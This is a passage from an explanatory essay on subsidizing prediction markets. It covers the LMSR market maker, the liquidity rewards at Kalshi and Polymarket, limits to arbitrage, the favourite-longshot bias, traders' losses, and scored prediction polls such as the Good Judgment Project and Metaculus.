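*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) derives the same result for any number of outcomes. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combination bets, shows that if the closing prices are right, the sponsor's expected loss is also *b* times the divergence between the opening and closing prices.

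Near 50%, the divergence is roughly twice the square of the price change. When the correction needed is half as large, a trader buys fewer contracts and earns less on each, so the reward falls to about a quarter. The table shows how this affects a sponsor who wants to cover $250 of research.

| Correction | Expected reward if *b* = $1,000 | *b* needed for a $250 reward | Sponsor's maximum loss at that *b* |
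|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | $5 | $49,900 | $34,600 |
| 50% to 60% | $20 | $12,400 | $8,600 |
| 50% to 80% | $193 | $1,300 | $900 |

The main practical weakness of the LMSR is how much money the sponsor and the trader must put at risk. Research on a question that people already follow will more often move the estimate by 10 points than by 30, and the sponsor has to risk $8,600 to pay $250 for a 10-point correction. The trader has to be fairly rich too, because making that correction means staking about $2,770 with a 40% chance of losing all of it.

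Sponsors risk losing even more on long shots. If a market opens at 2% and the correct probability is 4%, a $250 reward requires a *b* of about $31,500. The sponsor would then lose about $123,000 if the event happened and traders had anticipated it.

With a *b* of $12,400, it takes roughly 500 contracts to move a 50-cent price by a cent, which makes the market about as deep as Kyle's was with noise of 5,000 contracts. An informed trader in Kyle's market pays one price for the whole order, and so buys only enough to move the price halfway to their belief. An LMSR trader pays slightly more for each contract than for the one before, and keeps buying until the price matches their belief. If a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 70 cents, the LMSR trader expects a profit of about $1,020, compared with $500 for the trader in Kyle's market.

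Other formulas spread the depth differently. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) includes one for a market maker with logarithmic utility:

*C*(*y*, *n*) = −*b* + ½(*y* + *n*) + ½√(4*b*² + (*y* − *n*)²)

With the same *b*, it is exactly as deep as the LMSR at 50 cents, but at 2 cents it takes about three and a half times as many contracts to move the price by a given amount as it does in the LMSR. In return for that extra depth, the sponsor can lose up to $1,000 instead of $693.

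With the LMSR, a sponsor can combine several related questions in one market without raising its maximum loss. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives the example of rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Three separate markets with *b* = $1,000 cap the sponsor's total loss at $2,079. One market on all eight combinations of wet and dry days has the same cap, and it also lets people bet on rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday. Such a bet doesn't change the market's estimate of the chance of rain on Monday, and Hanson proved that with three or more outcomes only logarithmic rules have this property. The obstacle is that the computation needed to update prices can grow explosively with the number of questions.

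### Other ways to spend a subsidy

Kalshi and Polymarket both match traders through order books, and their main subsidy is a payment to makers, the traders who leave limit orders in the book for others to accept. Makers collect this payment even if nobody accepts their orders, but they risk trading with someone better informed.

Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* offers between $1 and $1,000 per market per day and runs until January 1, 2027. Kalshi checks the order book once a second. Nobody earns anything for that second unless each side holds a target amount, set between 100 and 20,000 contracts. Larger orders earn more, and orders at better prices generally do too. In Kalshi's example, a market offers $100 but has enough orders on both sides only 80% of the time. A maker with a 20% share of the score gets $16, and Kalshi keeps $20 for the time when there were too few orders.

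Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* work similarly, but Polymarket checks orders once a minute. If the maximum distance from the midpoint is 3 cents, an order 1 cent away earns four times as much per contract as one 2 cents away. Someone who quotes only one side gets a third of the credit, or none if the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90.

The spring version of Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* set aside over $5 million for April 2026, all for sports and esports. Each English Premier League match got $10,000, each Champions League quarter-final $24,000, and each chess game $100. In August, Polymarket added up to $1 million for cryptocurrency price contracts lasting five minutes to four hours.

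Van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* reported that Polymarket now lets anyone sponsor rewards on any market. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* explains that these add to whatever the exchange already pays. This is the closest a large real-money exchange has come to Hanson's idea of a sponsor who pays to have a particular question answered.

The best-documented case is Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. On February 17, 2026, somebody added about $70,000 to the contract's liquidity rewards. *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*, by Telonex, a company that sells prediction market data, compares the week before with the three days after. The amount on offer at the best price rose 23.5-fold, the cost of pushing the price up by a cent rose nearly eightfold, and the number of active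 market makers rose from 302 to 639. The spread didn't change, because it was already at the minimum of about a tenth of a cent.

The subsidy certainly increased liquidity and made the price harder to manipulate, but it's hard to see what information it could have added. Telonex itself observes that no new data arrive in this market, so even with a deep order book, there was little for a researcher to find out.

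Even where there is something to find out, part of a reward for limit orders goes to people who do no research. In the earlier example based on Glosten and Milgrom's model, the market maker breaks even by buying at 43 cents and selling at 57. If a sponsor pays for a spread of 48 to 52 instead, the market maker loses $3.60 per 100 arrivals at those opening prices. Informed traders get 51 cents of that, which raises their profit from $4.29 to $4.80. Noise traders keep the other $3.09 because they lose less on each trade. The example probably understates the informed traders' share, because it leaves out the larger orders they can place in a deeper market. Still, in a busy market much of the sponsor's money will go to reducing noise traders' losses, which already paid for research.

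Exchanges also contract with trading firms. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, which took effect in March 2024, required firms to quote in designated contracts during specified hours. The stated aim was more efficient pricing. Under Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*, firms bid the smallest reward they would accept for meeting the exchange's requirements. This auction should keep the exchange's costs down, but the exchange is paying firms to be present in the market, and a firm can meet its obligations without having a view on the event.

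A fourth method is to pay traders interest on their positions, because tying up money without interest makes long-dated contracts unattractive. In spring 2026, Polymarket was paying 4% a year from its own treasury on positions in certain long-running markets, including those on the 2028 presidential election and on whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. It said the purpose was to keep long-term pricing accurate.

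Interest removes a real obstacle, but mistaken holders earn the same 4% as informed ones. So does someone who holds equal numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts, who contributes no opinion and is in effect using the market as a savings account.

Rebates resemble subsidies, but other traders fund them. According to Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, the exchange charged a fee to traders who accepted standing offers and, under the rules in force until November 20, 2026, passed 15% to 25% of it to the traders who had posted those offers. On a political contract priced at 50 cents, the fee was 1 cent. This arrangement makes it cheaper to post offers but more expensive to act on new information, so it could either encourage or discourage research.

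### Where the money leaks

A sponsor pays for any correction to the price, whether it took a month of research or a glance at the news. Suppose an LMSR market has a *b* of $12,400, and a researcher earns an expected profit of $250 by moving the price from 50% to 60%. If the market stays open until the result is announced, somebody will push the price to 0% or 100%. The sponsor then loses the maximum of $8,600, and on average 97% of it goes to whoever reacts fastest to news that would soon have been public anyway.

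The simplest protection is to stop trading before the news arrives, which works for a scheduled announcement but much less well for a war or a resignation. *When should prediction markets be subsidized?*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, describes an offer to sell 100 contracts at 60 cents as a bounty of up to $40 for information. The bounty is wasted if the information would have been public a second later, so the post recommends keeping subsidized markets closed when information spreads freely.

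The exchanges' sports rewards do the opposite. Polymarket allotted $7,200 of the $10,000 for a Premier League match to the period during play. Everybody learns of a goal within seconds, so market makers need paying mainly to cover their losses to faster traders, who accept their offers before they can update them. These rewards may make sense for an exchange that earns fees on trading, but they are close to useless as a way to buy forecasts.

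Fees can reduce this kind of leakage. On Polymarket's 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts, fast traders made steady, nearly riskless profits from prices that lagged behind the market. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* reported that the exchange responded by charging a fee and giving the money to makers. According to the article, the fee reached about 3.15% on a 50-cent contract, which was more than these traders typically made. The same fee would also discourage a researcher from trading to correct a small error in the price.

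Wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or a partner, is a danger whenever a sponsor pays for activity. Until September 1, 2026, Kalshi ran a cashback program that paid members according to how much they traded. Two friends who sell each other the same contract back and forth add to the volume without learning anything or taking any risk, and they profit if the cashback exceeds the fees.

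Exchanges write rules against this. Kalshi's *Combo Incentive Program* doesn't count trades between two of its own participants. Polymarket's *Incentive Programs*, which cover its US exchange, limit each participant to 10% of the week's incentive money. According to *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026), staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission issued an advisory in August 2026 on exchanges' filings for incentive programs, signaling closer scrutiny of programs for event contracts.

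The LMSR needs no such rules. Its cost function depends only on how many contracts it has sold, so a trader who buys and immediately sells back the same amount gets back exactly what they paid. Hanson points out that traders as a group can take no more from the LMSR than a single forecaster could by making the final report.

That protection depends on *b* staying the same. Suppose *b* is $100, and a trader who thinks the right price is 50% pushes it to 80%, at an expected loss of $22. If *b* then jumps to $1,000 with the price still at 80%, the same trader can expect to make $223 by pushing it back to 50%, so the sponsor has paid the trader to correct the trader's own error. *Futarchy Liquidity Details*, a post on Hanson's blog, recommends changing liquidity gradually for this reason. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) studies market makers that adjust liquidity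 while keeping their losses bounded.

### When a subsidy is worth paying

A sponsor is often the only buyer of a piece of information, and needn't pay its full value. Hanson's blog post suggests starting with almost no liquidity and raising it steadily. Suppose two analysts could each discover that a 50% price should be 60%, one at a cost of $50 and the other at $120. The first can cover the cost once the liquidity parameter, *b*, reaches about $2,500. If the first waits for a bigger reward, the second will take it when *b* reaches about $6,000. So the sponsor can expect to pay about $120 at most, without knowing either analyst's costs. The Ethereum forum post describes a similar scheme as a reverse Dutch auction, in which the buyer keeps raising the offer until somebody accepts.

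The scheme works less well if each analyst has a different part of the relevant information. A commenter on the forum post explained that, with two analysts, the first to trade makes a little money but reveals what they know to the other, who can then combine both parts and make a lot. Both may therefore wait.

The information also has to be something that wouldn't become public anyway. The forum post contrasts a sports match, where the public learns everything at the same moment, with private knowledge about an organization, which might otherwise stay hidden. Tetlock and Hahn's result also favors questions with little other trading, but most current rewards go to heavily traded ones. Polymarket offered $10,000 for one Premier League match. That would cover the entire maximum loss on an LMSR market with a *b* of $14,400, which would pay about $290 for correcting the price from 50% to 60%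 on a question that nobody else is betting on.

Somebody also has to be able to act on the answer. The blog post suggests cutting the liquidity subsidy as the decision becomes clearer, roughly in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the decision will be yes. When one choice is 90% likely, the subsidy should be about a third of its level at 50%.

Consider a company with a project that would make $40,000 if a regulation passes and lose $50,000 if it doesn't. At a 50% chance of passage, the project loses $5,000 on average, so the company turns it down. Suppose that research would move the estimate to either 60% or 40%, with equal probability. At 60% the project is worth $4,000, and at 40% the company still turns it down, so the research is worth $2,000 on average. The company can buy this research through an LMSR market with a *b* of $12,400, at an expected cost of $250 if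 it closes the market before the vote. If it leaves the market open until the result is known, it pays $8,600, which is more than the research is worth.

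## The case that traders' errors distort prices instead

A prediction market's price stays accurate only if someone with better information trades to correct its errors, whether that trader's profit comes from noise traders or a sponsor. In Kyle's model, the informed trader has unlimited money and doesn't mind risk. Real traders have limited budgets, may need their money back before the contract settles, and often prefer betting on a football match to betting on a disease outbreak. Most objections to prediction markets are based on these facts.

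### Errors that grow before they shrink

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990) that traders who push a price away from an asset's true value need not lose money and eventually drop out. The economist Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that they would, because they must be buying high and selling low.

The asset in their model pays the same fixed income as a savings account, with no uncertainty at all, so it ought to cost exactly $1. Noise traders make up a share *m* of the market and misjudge next period's price by a random amount *e*. Everyone buys when young and has to sell when old. An informed trader who buys below $1 is therefore taking a risk, because the next generation of noise traders may be even gloomier. If the errors average zero, the price is

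*p* = 1 + *me*/(1 + *r*) − 2γ*m*²*s*² / [*r*(1 + *r*)²]

where *r* is the interest rate, *s*² is the variance of the errors and γ measures how much traders dislike risk. The middle term comes from the current error. The last term is a discount that traders demand for the risk of future errors. If half the traders are noise traders, *s* is 10 cents, *r* is 5% and γ is 1, the asset costs 91 cents on average and typically strays about 5 cents to either side.

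Prediction markets avoid part of this problem. The discount arises because somebody has to hold the asset, but event contracts come in opposite pairs, so the same risk makes "yes" and "no" equally unattractive and neither gets cheaper. The discount also lets noise traders in the model earn more than informed traders, by holding more of the cheap asset. Without the discount, noise traders lose money on average, as Friedman expected, although De Long and colleagues point out that new ones may keep arriving. The middle term remains, however, so prices can still swing with the crowd's mood.

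A settlement date also helps. Noise traders' moods deter informed traders only if the moods last at least about as long as informed traders can wait. Suppose an election contract costs 60 cents when the candidate's true chance is 50%, and an informed trader buys "no" for 40 cents. Enthusiasm for the candidate then pushes "yes" up to 70 cents, so "no" sells for only 30. A trader who has to sell now loses 10 cents per contract, but one who can wait for the result still expects to make 10 cents.

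But a patient trader still loses if the candidate wins. Someone following the Kelly criterion would stake only a sixth of their money on this bet. De Long and colleagues note that a known end date doesn't remove the problem if the final payment is uncertain, as it nearly always is for an event contract. The best protection is to spread money across many unrelated contracts. A firm can do that with thousands of ball games, but there is only one presidential election every four years, and bets on individual states tend to lose together.

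Informed traders can also run out of money. Shleifer and Vishny observed in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that professionals mostly trade with other people's money, and that their investors judge them by recent results. In the paper's numerical example, an asset is worth $1, but noise traders' pessimism alone would push the price down to 70 cents. Informed traders have 20 cents per unit to spend, so their buying raises the price to 90 cents.

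The pessimism deepens by another 10 cents. If the informed traders still had 20 cents, the price would fall to 80. But their holdings have lost value and their disappointed investors withdraw a little more, which leaves them with about 16 cents. The price therefore falls to 76 cents, and the informed traders end up selling some of the asset when its price is lowest. Even without withdrawals the price would fall to 77 cents, so most of the extra fall comes from the losses themselves.

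Even in this model, informed traders make money on average and move prices toward the true value. But they are least able to correct prices when the error is largest, which is also when people relying on the price most need the correction.

How much this matters for a prediction market depends on whose money is in it. Buyers of event contracts pay their maximum possible loss upfront, so nobody can demand more from them later unless they borrowed the money. Hobbyists also have no outside investors. The institutions now arriving on Kalshi have more money to trade with, but some of them presumably have investors who can withdraw it.

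### Money tied up until settlement

Suppose an event is practically impossible, but its "yes" contract costs 5 cents and settles in two years. A trader can buy "no" for 95 cents and later collect a dollar, a return of about 2.6% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, the trader earns more there than by correcting the error.

The same reasoning applies to any contract. With *T* years to go and an interest rate of *r*, a dollar paid at settlement is worth *d* = 1/(1 + *r*)^*T* today. If the event's true chance is *q*, buying "yes" beats the savings account only when the price is below *qd*. Buying "no" beats it only when the price is above 1 − (1 − *q*)*d*. Between these limits, no trader who plans to hold until settlement has a reason to correct the price. The table shows the limits, in cents, when interest is 4%.

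| Time to settlement | True chance near 0% | True chance 50% | True chance 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 to 1.0 | 49.5 to 50.5 | 89.1 to 90.1 |
| 1 year | 0 to 3.8 | 48.1 to 51.9 | 86.5 to 90.4 |
| 2 years | 0 to 7.5 | 46.2 to 53.8 | 83.2 to 90.8 |
| 4 years | 0 to 14.5 | 42.7 to 57.3 | 76.9 to 91.5 |

When an event's true chance is 50%, the price could be too high or too low. For unlikely events, nearly all the room for error is above the true chance, and for likely events nearly all of it is below. So a year before settlement, a contract on something like the return of Jesus Christ could cost almost 4 cents even if every informed trader thought it was impossible.

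Traders don't always have to wait for a contract to settle, though. If the people buying "yes" at 5 cents lose interest after a month and the price drops to 3, a "no" contract bought for 95 cents sells for 97, a 2.1% return in a month and far better than a savings account. But traders can't count on the mistaken buyers changing their minds that soon. Interest on positions, which Polymarket has paid for some long-running contracts, is more dependable, and at the market rate it removes nearly all of the disadvantage of waiting.

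### A price is not an average opinion

A price of 70 cents might also be a weaker guide to traders' beliefs than it seems. In Manski's model, it means that 70% of traders put the chance above 70%, but we can't tell from the price how far above, or how low the other 30% put it.

The average belief is lowest if the 70% put the probability only just above the price and everyone else thinks the event is impossible, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0, or 49%. It is highest if the 70% are certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the probability only just below the price, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 91%. Replacing 0.7 with *p* and 0.3 with 1 − *p* gives Manski's general limits, *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At a price of 5 cents, the average could be anything from 0.25% to 9.75%.

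Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is a worst case. In Manski's model, someone who puts the chance at 71% when the price is 70 cents stakes their entire budget, just as someone who is certain would. Wolfers and Zitzewitz instead gave traders logarithmic utility, which amounts to following the Kelly criterion. A trader with wealth *w* and belief *q* buys the number of contracts, *x*, that maximizes

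*q* ln(*w* + *x*(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *q*) ln(*w* − *xp*)

The best choice is *x* = *w*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where a negative number means betting on "no". Every bet needs someone on the other side, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders. This happens only when

*p* = (sum of *wq*) / (sum of *w*)

which is the average belief weighted by wealth. For example, if one trader has $3,000 and believes 80%, and another has $1,000 and believes 40%, the price is 70 cents. The first trader buys 1,429 contracts, and the second takes the other side of all of them.

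If traders have other attitudes to risk, the price doesn't exactly match their average belief. In the paper's simulations, when beliefs spanned 10 percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average. The gap was wider when traders disagreed more and when the price was near zero or a dollar.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also estimated what people believed about George W. Bush's chances on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election. A contract on his re-election cost 55 cents on TradeSports, while polls suggested that about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. If traders' beliefs were like the public's, only some patterns of belief fit both numbers. Under every set of assumptions the two economists tried, including Manski's, people on average gave Bush a chance of between 54% and 59%.

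That seems a good answer for ordinary prices. Reaching either of Manski's limits requires traders to split into two groups, one completely certain and the other with beliefs very close to the price. His warning matters more for long shots, where a gap of a few cents can be larger than the true probability.

The average opinion isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. If nine traders are guessing and the tenth has done the research, the best price would reflect only the tenth trader's opinion. Weighting opinions by wealth helps if good forecasters tend to get rich from their forecasts, but it could easily hurt if traders got their money some other way.

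### Slow reactions to news

Prices can be wrong even when every trader interprets the news correctly. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, give the example of a football match between Italy and Denmark. Traders disagree about the teams from the start, and those who live further south are more optimistic about Italy. Each has a limited amount of money and puts all of it on one team.

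Then a player's injury improves Italy's chances, and everyone agrees by how much. "Italy" contracts get more expensive, so Italy's southern supporters can afford fewer of them. "Denmark" contracts get cheaper, so northerners can afford more. For purchases of the two contracts to balance, the price of "Italy" has to stay low enough that some northerners switch to it. The trader who is indifferent between the two contracts, and whose opinion therefore determines the price, is now someone who started out more doubtful about Italy.

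The effect can be large. Suppose the traders' initial opinions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the injury is four times as likely to be reported if Italy is going to win. A neutral observer who started at 50% would now give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. With opinions spread this way, the model's equation makes the market's odds the square root of the observer's, so they are 2 to 1 and the price is 67 cents. If traders follow the Kelly criterion instead of staking everything, the price is 72 cents, which is closer to 80 but still too low.

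Few real crowds disagree this much, and the error shrinks when traders' initial beliefs are closer together. A trader with plenty of money and no fixed opinion about football would also buy "Italy" at 67 cents and keep buying until the price reached 80. So this objection, too, depends mainly on limits to how much people can bet. A rule like PredictIt's old $850 cap would make the problem worse.

### Why long shots cost too much

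The square-root rule also applies in the other direction. If the news had been bad for Italy and the observer's estimate had fallen to 20%, the price would have been 33 cents. This is one explanation for the favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of unlikely outcomes to cost too much and likely ones too little. Economists first studied the bias at racetracks. *Makers and Takers*, by Whelan, Bürgi and Deng, found a similar pattern on Kalshi, where people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost very heavily on average.

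Some buyers may enjoy long shots, as people enjoy lottery tickets, or may overestimate small chances. According to the Roosevelt Institute, casual traders lose a disproportionate amount betting on very unlikely events, while the top earners rarely bet that such events will happen. Popular long shots include parlays, extreme comebacks in sport, and "mention" contracts, which pay if someone says a particular word at a particular event.

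A taste for long shots explains why some traders overpay, but not why others don't bet against them until the price is right. One reason is that betting against a long shot ties up a lot of money for a small return. If a contract worth 3 cents sells for 5, a trader has to put up 95 cents for an expected profit of 2 cents, or 2.1%. If a contract worth 50 cents sells for 52, the same expected profit requires only 48 cents, for a return of 4.2%. A long wait for settlement makes the first trade even less attractive. And on an exchange where the lowest price is one cent, a contract on a one-in-a-thousand event costs at least ten times what it is worth.

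In theory, the bias could also go the other way. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, traders who strongly dislike risk bet heavily only when they disagree with the price by a lot. People with extreme opinions then have more influence, which pushes prices toward zero or a dollar. The two economists found signs of this when they compared real-money prices with 1.4 million probabilities that players in a free contest had submitted for American football games. Where the prices differed from the players' average forecast, the prices were further from 50%.

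Someone who knows the size of the bias can correct for it, as the farmer in Tetlock and Hahn's model corrects for a price that underreacts. Whether an uncorrected price is good enough depends on its use. Pricing a 2% chance at 5 cents adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score, so a market can look very accurate overall even if it makes this error constantly. But someone who used that price to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster would think the risk was two and a half times as high as it is.

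### The money goes where the fun is

The distortions described so far affect questions that people already bet on. Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in the magazine Works in Progress that most useful questions never attract betting. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money"*, quotes their argument at length. Whitaker and Mazlish divide traders in any market into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who hope to profit from better analysis.

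Savers provide much of the money in the stock market, but pension funds have no reason to join a market where traders as a group lose money. Gamblers don't mind losing a little, but they want quick results. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found only £5,190 bet on who would win Wimbledon that summer, compared with £227,421 on a minor match then in progress in Naples, at a tournament with no player from the world's top 86. Even for the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the trading came in the last week before the vote.

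Without savers or gamblers, the sharps can trade only with each other. They then have less to win and, like Ann and Bob, more reason to worry that the person on the other side of the trade knows something they don't.

Prediction markets became popular once US regulators left them alone. As the commentator Richard Hanania has pointed out, this proved Whitaker and Mazlish wrong, since they had concluded that the markets would stay small even if governments removed every legal barrier. But he thinks the way the markets grew supports some of their larger points. The exchanges grew by offering the quick bets that Whitaker and Mazlish said gamblers wanted.

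There is little evidence that this growth has benefited other questions. In an analysis for the magazine Asterisk (2026), the head of a company that builds AI forecasters examined about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, most of them from January 2024 to March 2026. Only 6,797 were on questions that the author thought might be useful to people who weren't betting. Trading on these reached $534 million a month around the 2024 election and has since slipped to about $466 million, while the exchanges as a whole have grown enormously.

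Some serious subjects do attract money. Asterisk counted $3.8 billion in trading on risks such as military strikes and bank failures, with a median of $82,000 per market. But it also found that a story usually has to be big news before enough people will bet on it, so these markets are better for following a known danger than for discovering a new one. Kalshi's weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations drew an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders in one of them put the chance that German cases would exceed a certain level in the last week of December 2021 at 3%. Cases did exceed that level.

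Even these volumes exaggerate how much traders can earn from research, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose the $8,000 means 8,000 contracts, all traded by noise traders at 50 cents. The Roosevelt Institute puts the average bet on Kalshi at about $75, which would buy 150 contracts, so the market would have about 53 bets. If each bet is equally likely to be on either side, their net order has a standard deviation of about 1,100 contracts. In the one-round version of Kyle's model, if research typically moves the estimate by 20 cents, a lone researcher could expect to earn about $110. Earning $250 would take a volume of about $42,000, which is also Asterisk's median for recent useful markets. Doubling that profit would take four times as many bets.

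Questions that insiders can answer also tend to attract little trading, according to *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004), which gives the example of TradeSports contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement. On the new exchanges, however, people do sometimes bet against insiders. US prosecutors have charged a soldier with using secret information to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket from bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They have also charged a Google employee over a profit of more than $1.2 million from bets on the company's list of popular searches. If the charges are true, other traders took the losing side, perhaps because it hadn't occurred to them that anybody could already know the answer.

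### Whose losses pay for the forecast

Even if prices were perfectly accurate, it might be wrong to rely on traders' losses to produce them. The Block reported that Buterin sees nothing immoral in winning money from people with "dumb opinions", but finds it "cursed" to depend on it too much. A platform that depends on people losing money has a reason to attract them and encourage their mistakes. According to The Defiant, he worries about platforms designing products to draw in more impulse betting.

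The Roosevelt Institute estimates that ordinary users lost $583.5 million on Kalshi between July 2021 and May 2026. The estimate counts everyone who accepted a standing offer as an ordinary user, which is only roughly right because professionals accept offers too. If those professionals made money doing so, the ordinary users who accepted offers must have lost more than the estimate.

Most of the money that people lost on Kalshi couldn't have paid for a forecast that a government or a company would want. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of the losses, complex contracts such as parlays for more than $100 million, and "mention" contracts for more than $16 million. That leaves less than $96 million, about a sixth of the total, for everything else, including cryptocurrency prices as well as elections and the economy.

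Small losses across millions of people can also hide serious harm to a few. Fortune (2026) described a Kalshi user named Burmeister whose first bet was on a film's review score. He moved on to baseball and lost more than $2,000 in six months, which he said was all the money he had.

The simplest defense is that adults are free to spend their money on entertainment, and losing $20 on a game is no worse than spending it on a cinema ticket. This is reasonable if people know what they are paying. The Roosevelt Institute doubts that exchange users know this, because exchanges disclose little about who is on the other side of their bets.

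Another defense is that these people would otherwise lose their money to a bookmaker. Some surely would, but Burmeister called Kalshi his "entrance into gambling". Prediction markets don't seem to be cheaper, either. A study cited by the Roosevelt Institute found that the median user lost 8% of what they bet on prediction markets, compared with 5% at sportsbooks.

Gelman's post replies that informed traders also protect the mistaken ones. If they keep prices close to the truth, someone who bets at random pays a roughly fair price and loses little beyond the fees. Kyle's model partly supports this, since competition among informed traders reduces what they take from noise traders as a group. But the model also limits the argument, because nobody can recover the cost of research from noise traders who lose almost nothing.

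Buterin would prefer to replace naive bettors with hedgers. He imagines contracts tied to the prices of everyday goods and services in each region. An AI model on each user's device would analyze their spending and put together a basket of contracts that pays more when their cost of living rises.

Hedgers would know what they were paying for, which answers much of the moral objection, but they could also distort prices. If millions of tenants want protection against higher rents and few people want the opposite, the contract's price has to exceed the true probability of a rent increase before anyone will sell it to them. A newspaper quoting that price would overstate the risk. If the tenants' demand is easy to predict, it also wouldn't fund much research.

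That leaves sponsors, who can choose the question and know in advance the most they can lose. Whitaker and Mazlish see subsidies as the most likely way to make useful markets work, but they doubt that many sponsors will pay for them. Anyone can read a public price without paying. Companies and governments that want forecasts can also hire analysts, who can explain their reasoning and say how their forecasts would change if circumstances changed.

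## The case for scored forecasts without a market

Instead of running a market, a sponsor could ask many people for their probabilities and combine the answers. Supporters of this method, the prediction poll, think it can match a market's accuracy without anyone losing money. Its best-known success is the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led at the University of Pennsylvania. (The Tetlock of the rainfall model is a different person.) The project won the tournaments for forecasting world events that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Metaculus runs a similar system that anyone can join.

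### Paying people to be honest

Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that the obvious way to reward accuracy, paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened, encourages them to exaggerate. If a meteorologist who believes there is a 70% chance of rain says 70%, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the maximum payment. If she says 100%, she expects 0.7.

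Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to do best by reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score is one. Someone who believes *q* but reports *r* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't do anything about the last term, and the first is zero only when *r* = *q*.

The logarithmic score, on which the LMSR is built, is also proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by about 0.01 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if not. Metaculus bases its scores on this rule and accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

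Proper scores encourage hard work less than markets do. If research would have moved a forecaster from 60% to 70%, skipping it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, which is too little to justify an evening's work unless a lot of money depends on small differences in score.

Prizes can also remove the incentive to forecast honestly. If 100 people all believe 70% and only the best score wins a prize, someone who says 95% has a 70% chance of beating everyone who reported 70%. Contests with many questions reduce this problem because a run of lucky gambles is unlikely. Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, and considers this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

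Forecasters can also collude. If two of them believe 40% and 80%, they can both report 60%, which cuts their combined Brier penalty by 0.08 whether or not the event happens. The sponsor then can't tell which of them was closer. Neyman's thesis includes a payment rule that prevents this kind of collusion.

### Keeping forecasts up to date

A forecast made in January may be useless by June, so both organizations score people over the whole life of a question. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Good Judgment Project scored each person's latest forecast every day and averaged the results. For questions that people skipped, and for days before their first forecast, the project gave them the average score of the active forecasters in their group. People therefore gained from answering a question only if they could beat that average.

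Metaculus compares each person's logarithmic score with everyone else's. It gives zero for any time before a person's first forecast and for any time left over when a question ends early. For example, if a question asks whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, only a landing could end it early. Without the zeros for leftover time, a forecaster could take advantage of this by starting near 100% and lowering the number later.

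### Combining the answers

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which simply averaging forecasts wasn't enough to beat a market. Team polls beat the market only after the researchers favored recent forecasts, gave accurate people more weight and adjusted the result.

Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Good Judgment Project went further in its fourth season. It used only the most recent 20% of forecasts from its ordinary teams, and gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one. It also gave some extra weight to people who updated often, spent more time on the site or did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge.

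The last adjustment, extremizing, pushes the combined forecast away from 50%. Neyman illustrates the reason with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely. Two forecasters each see one flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. If they saw the same flip, two thirds is also the right combined forecast. But if they saw different flips, there have been two heads, so the right combined forecast is three quarters, while averaging their forecasts still gives two thirds.

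Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add a second reason. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster's error can raise it by at most one point but can lower it by a lot, so errors drag the average toward the middle. This doesn't affect the median much. Their formula turns a combined forecast *p* into

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

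where *a* is above 1 if the forecast should be more extreme.

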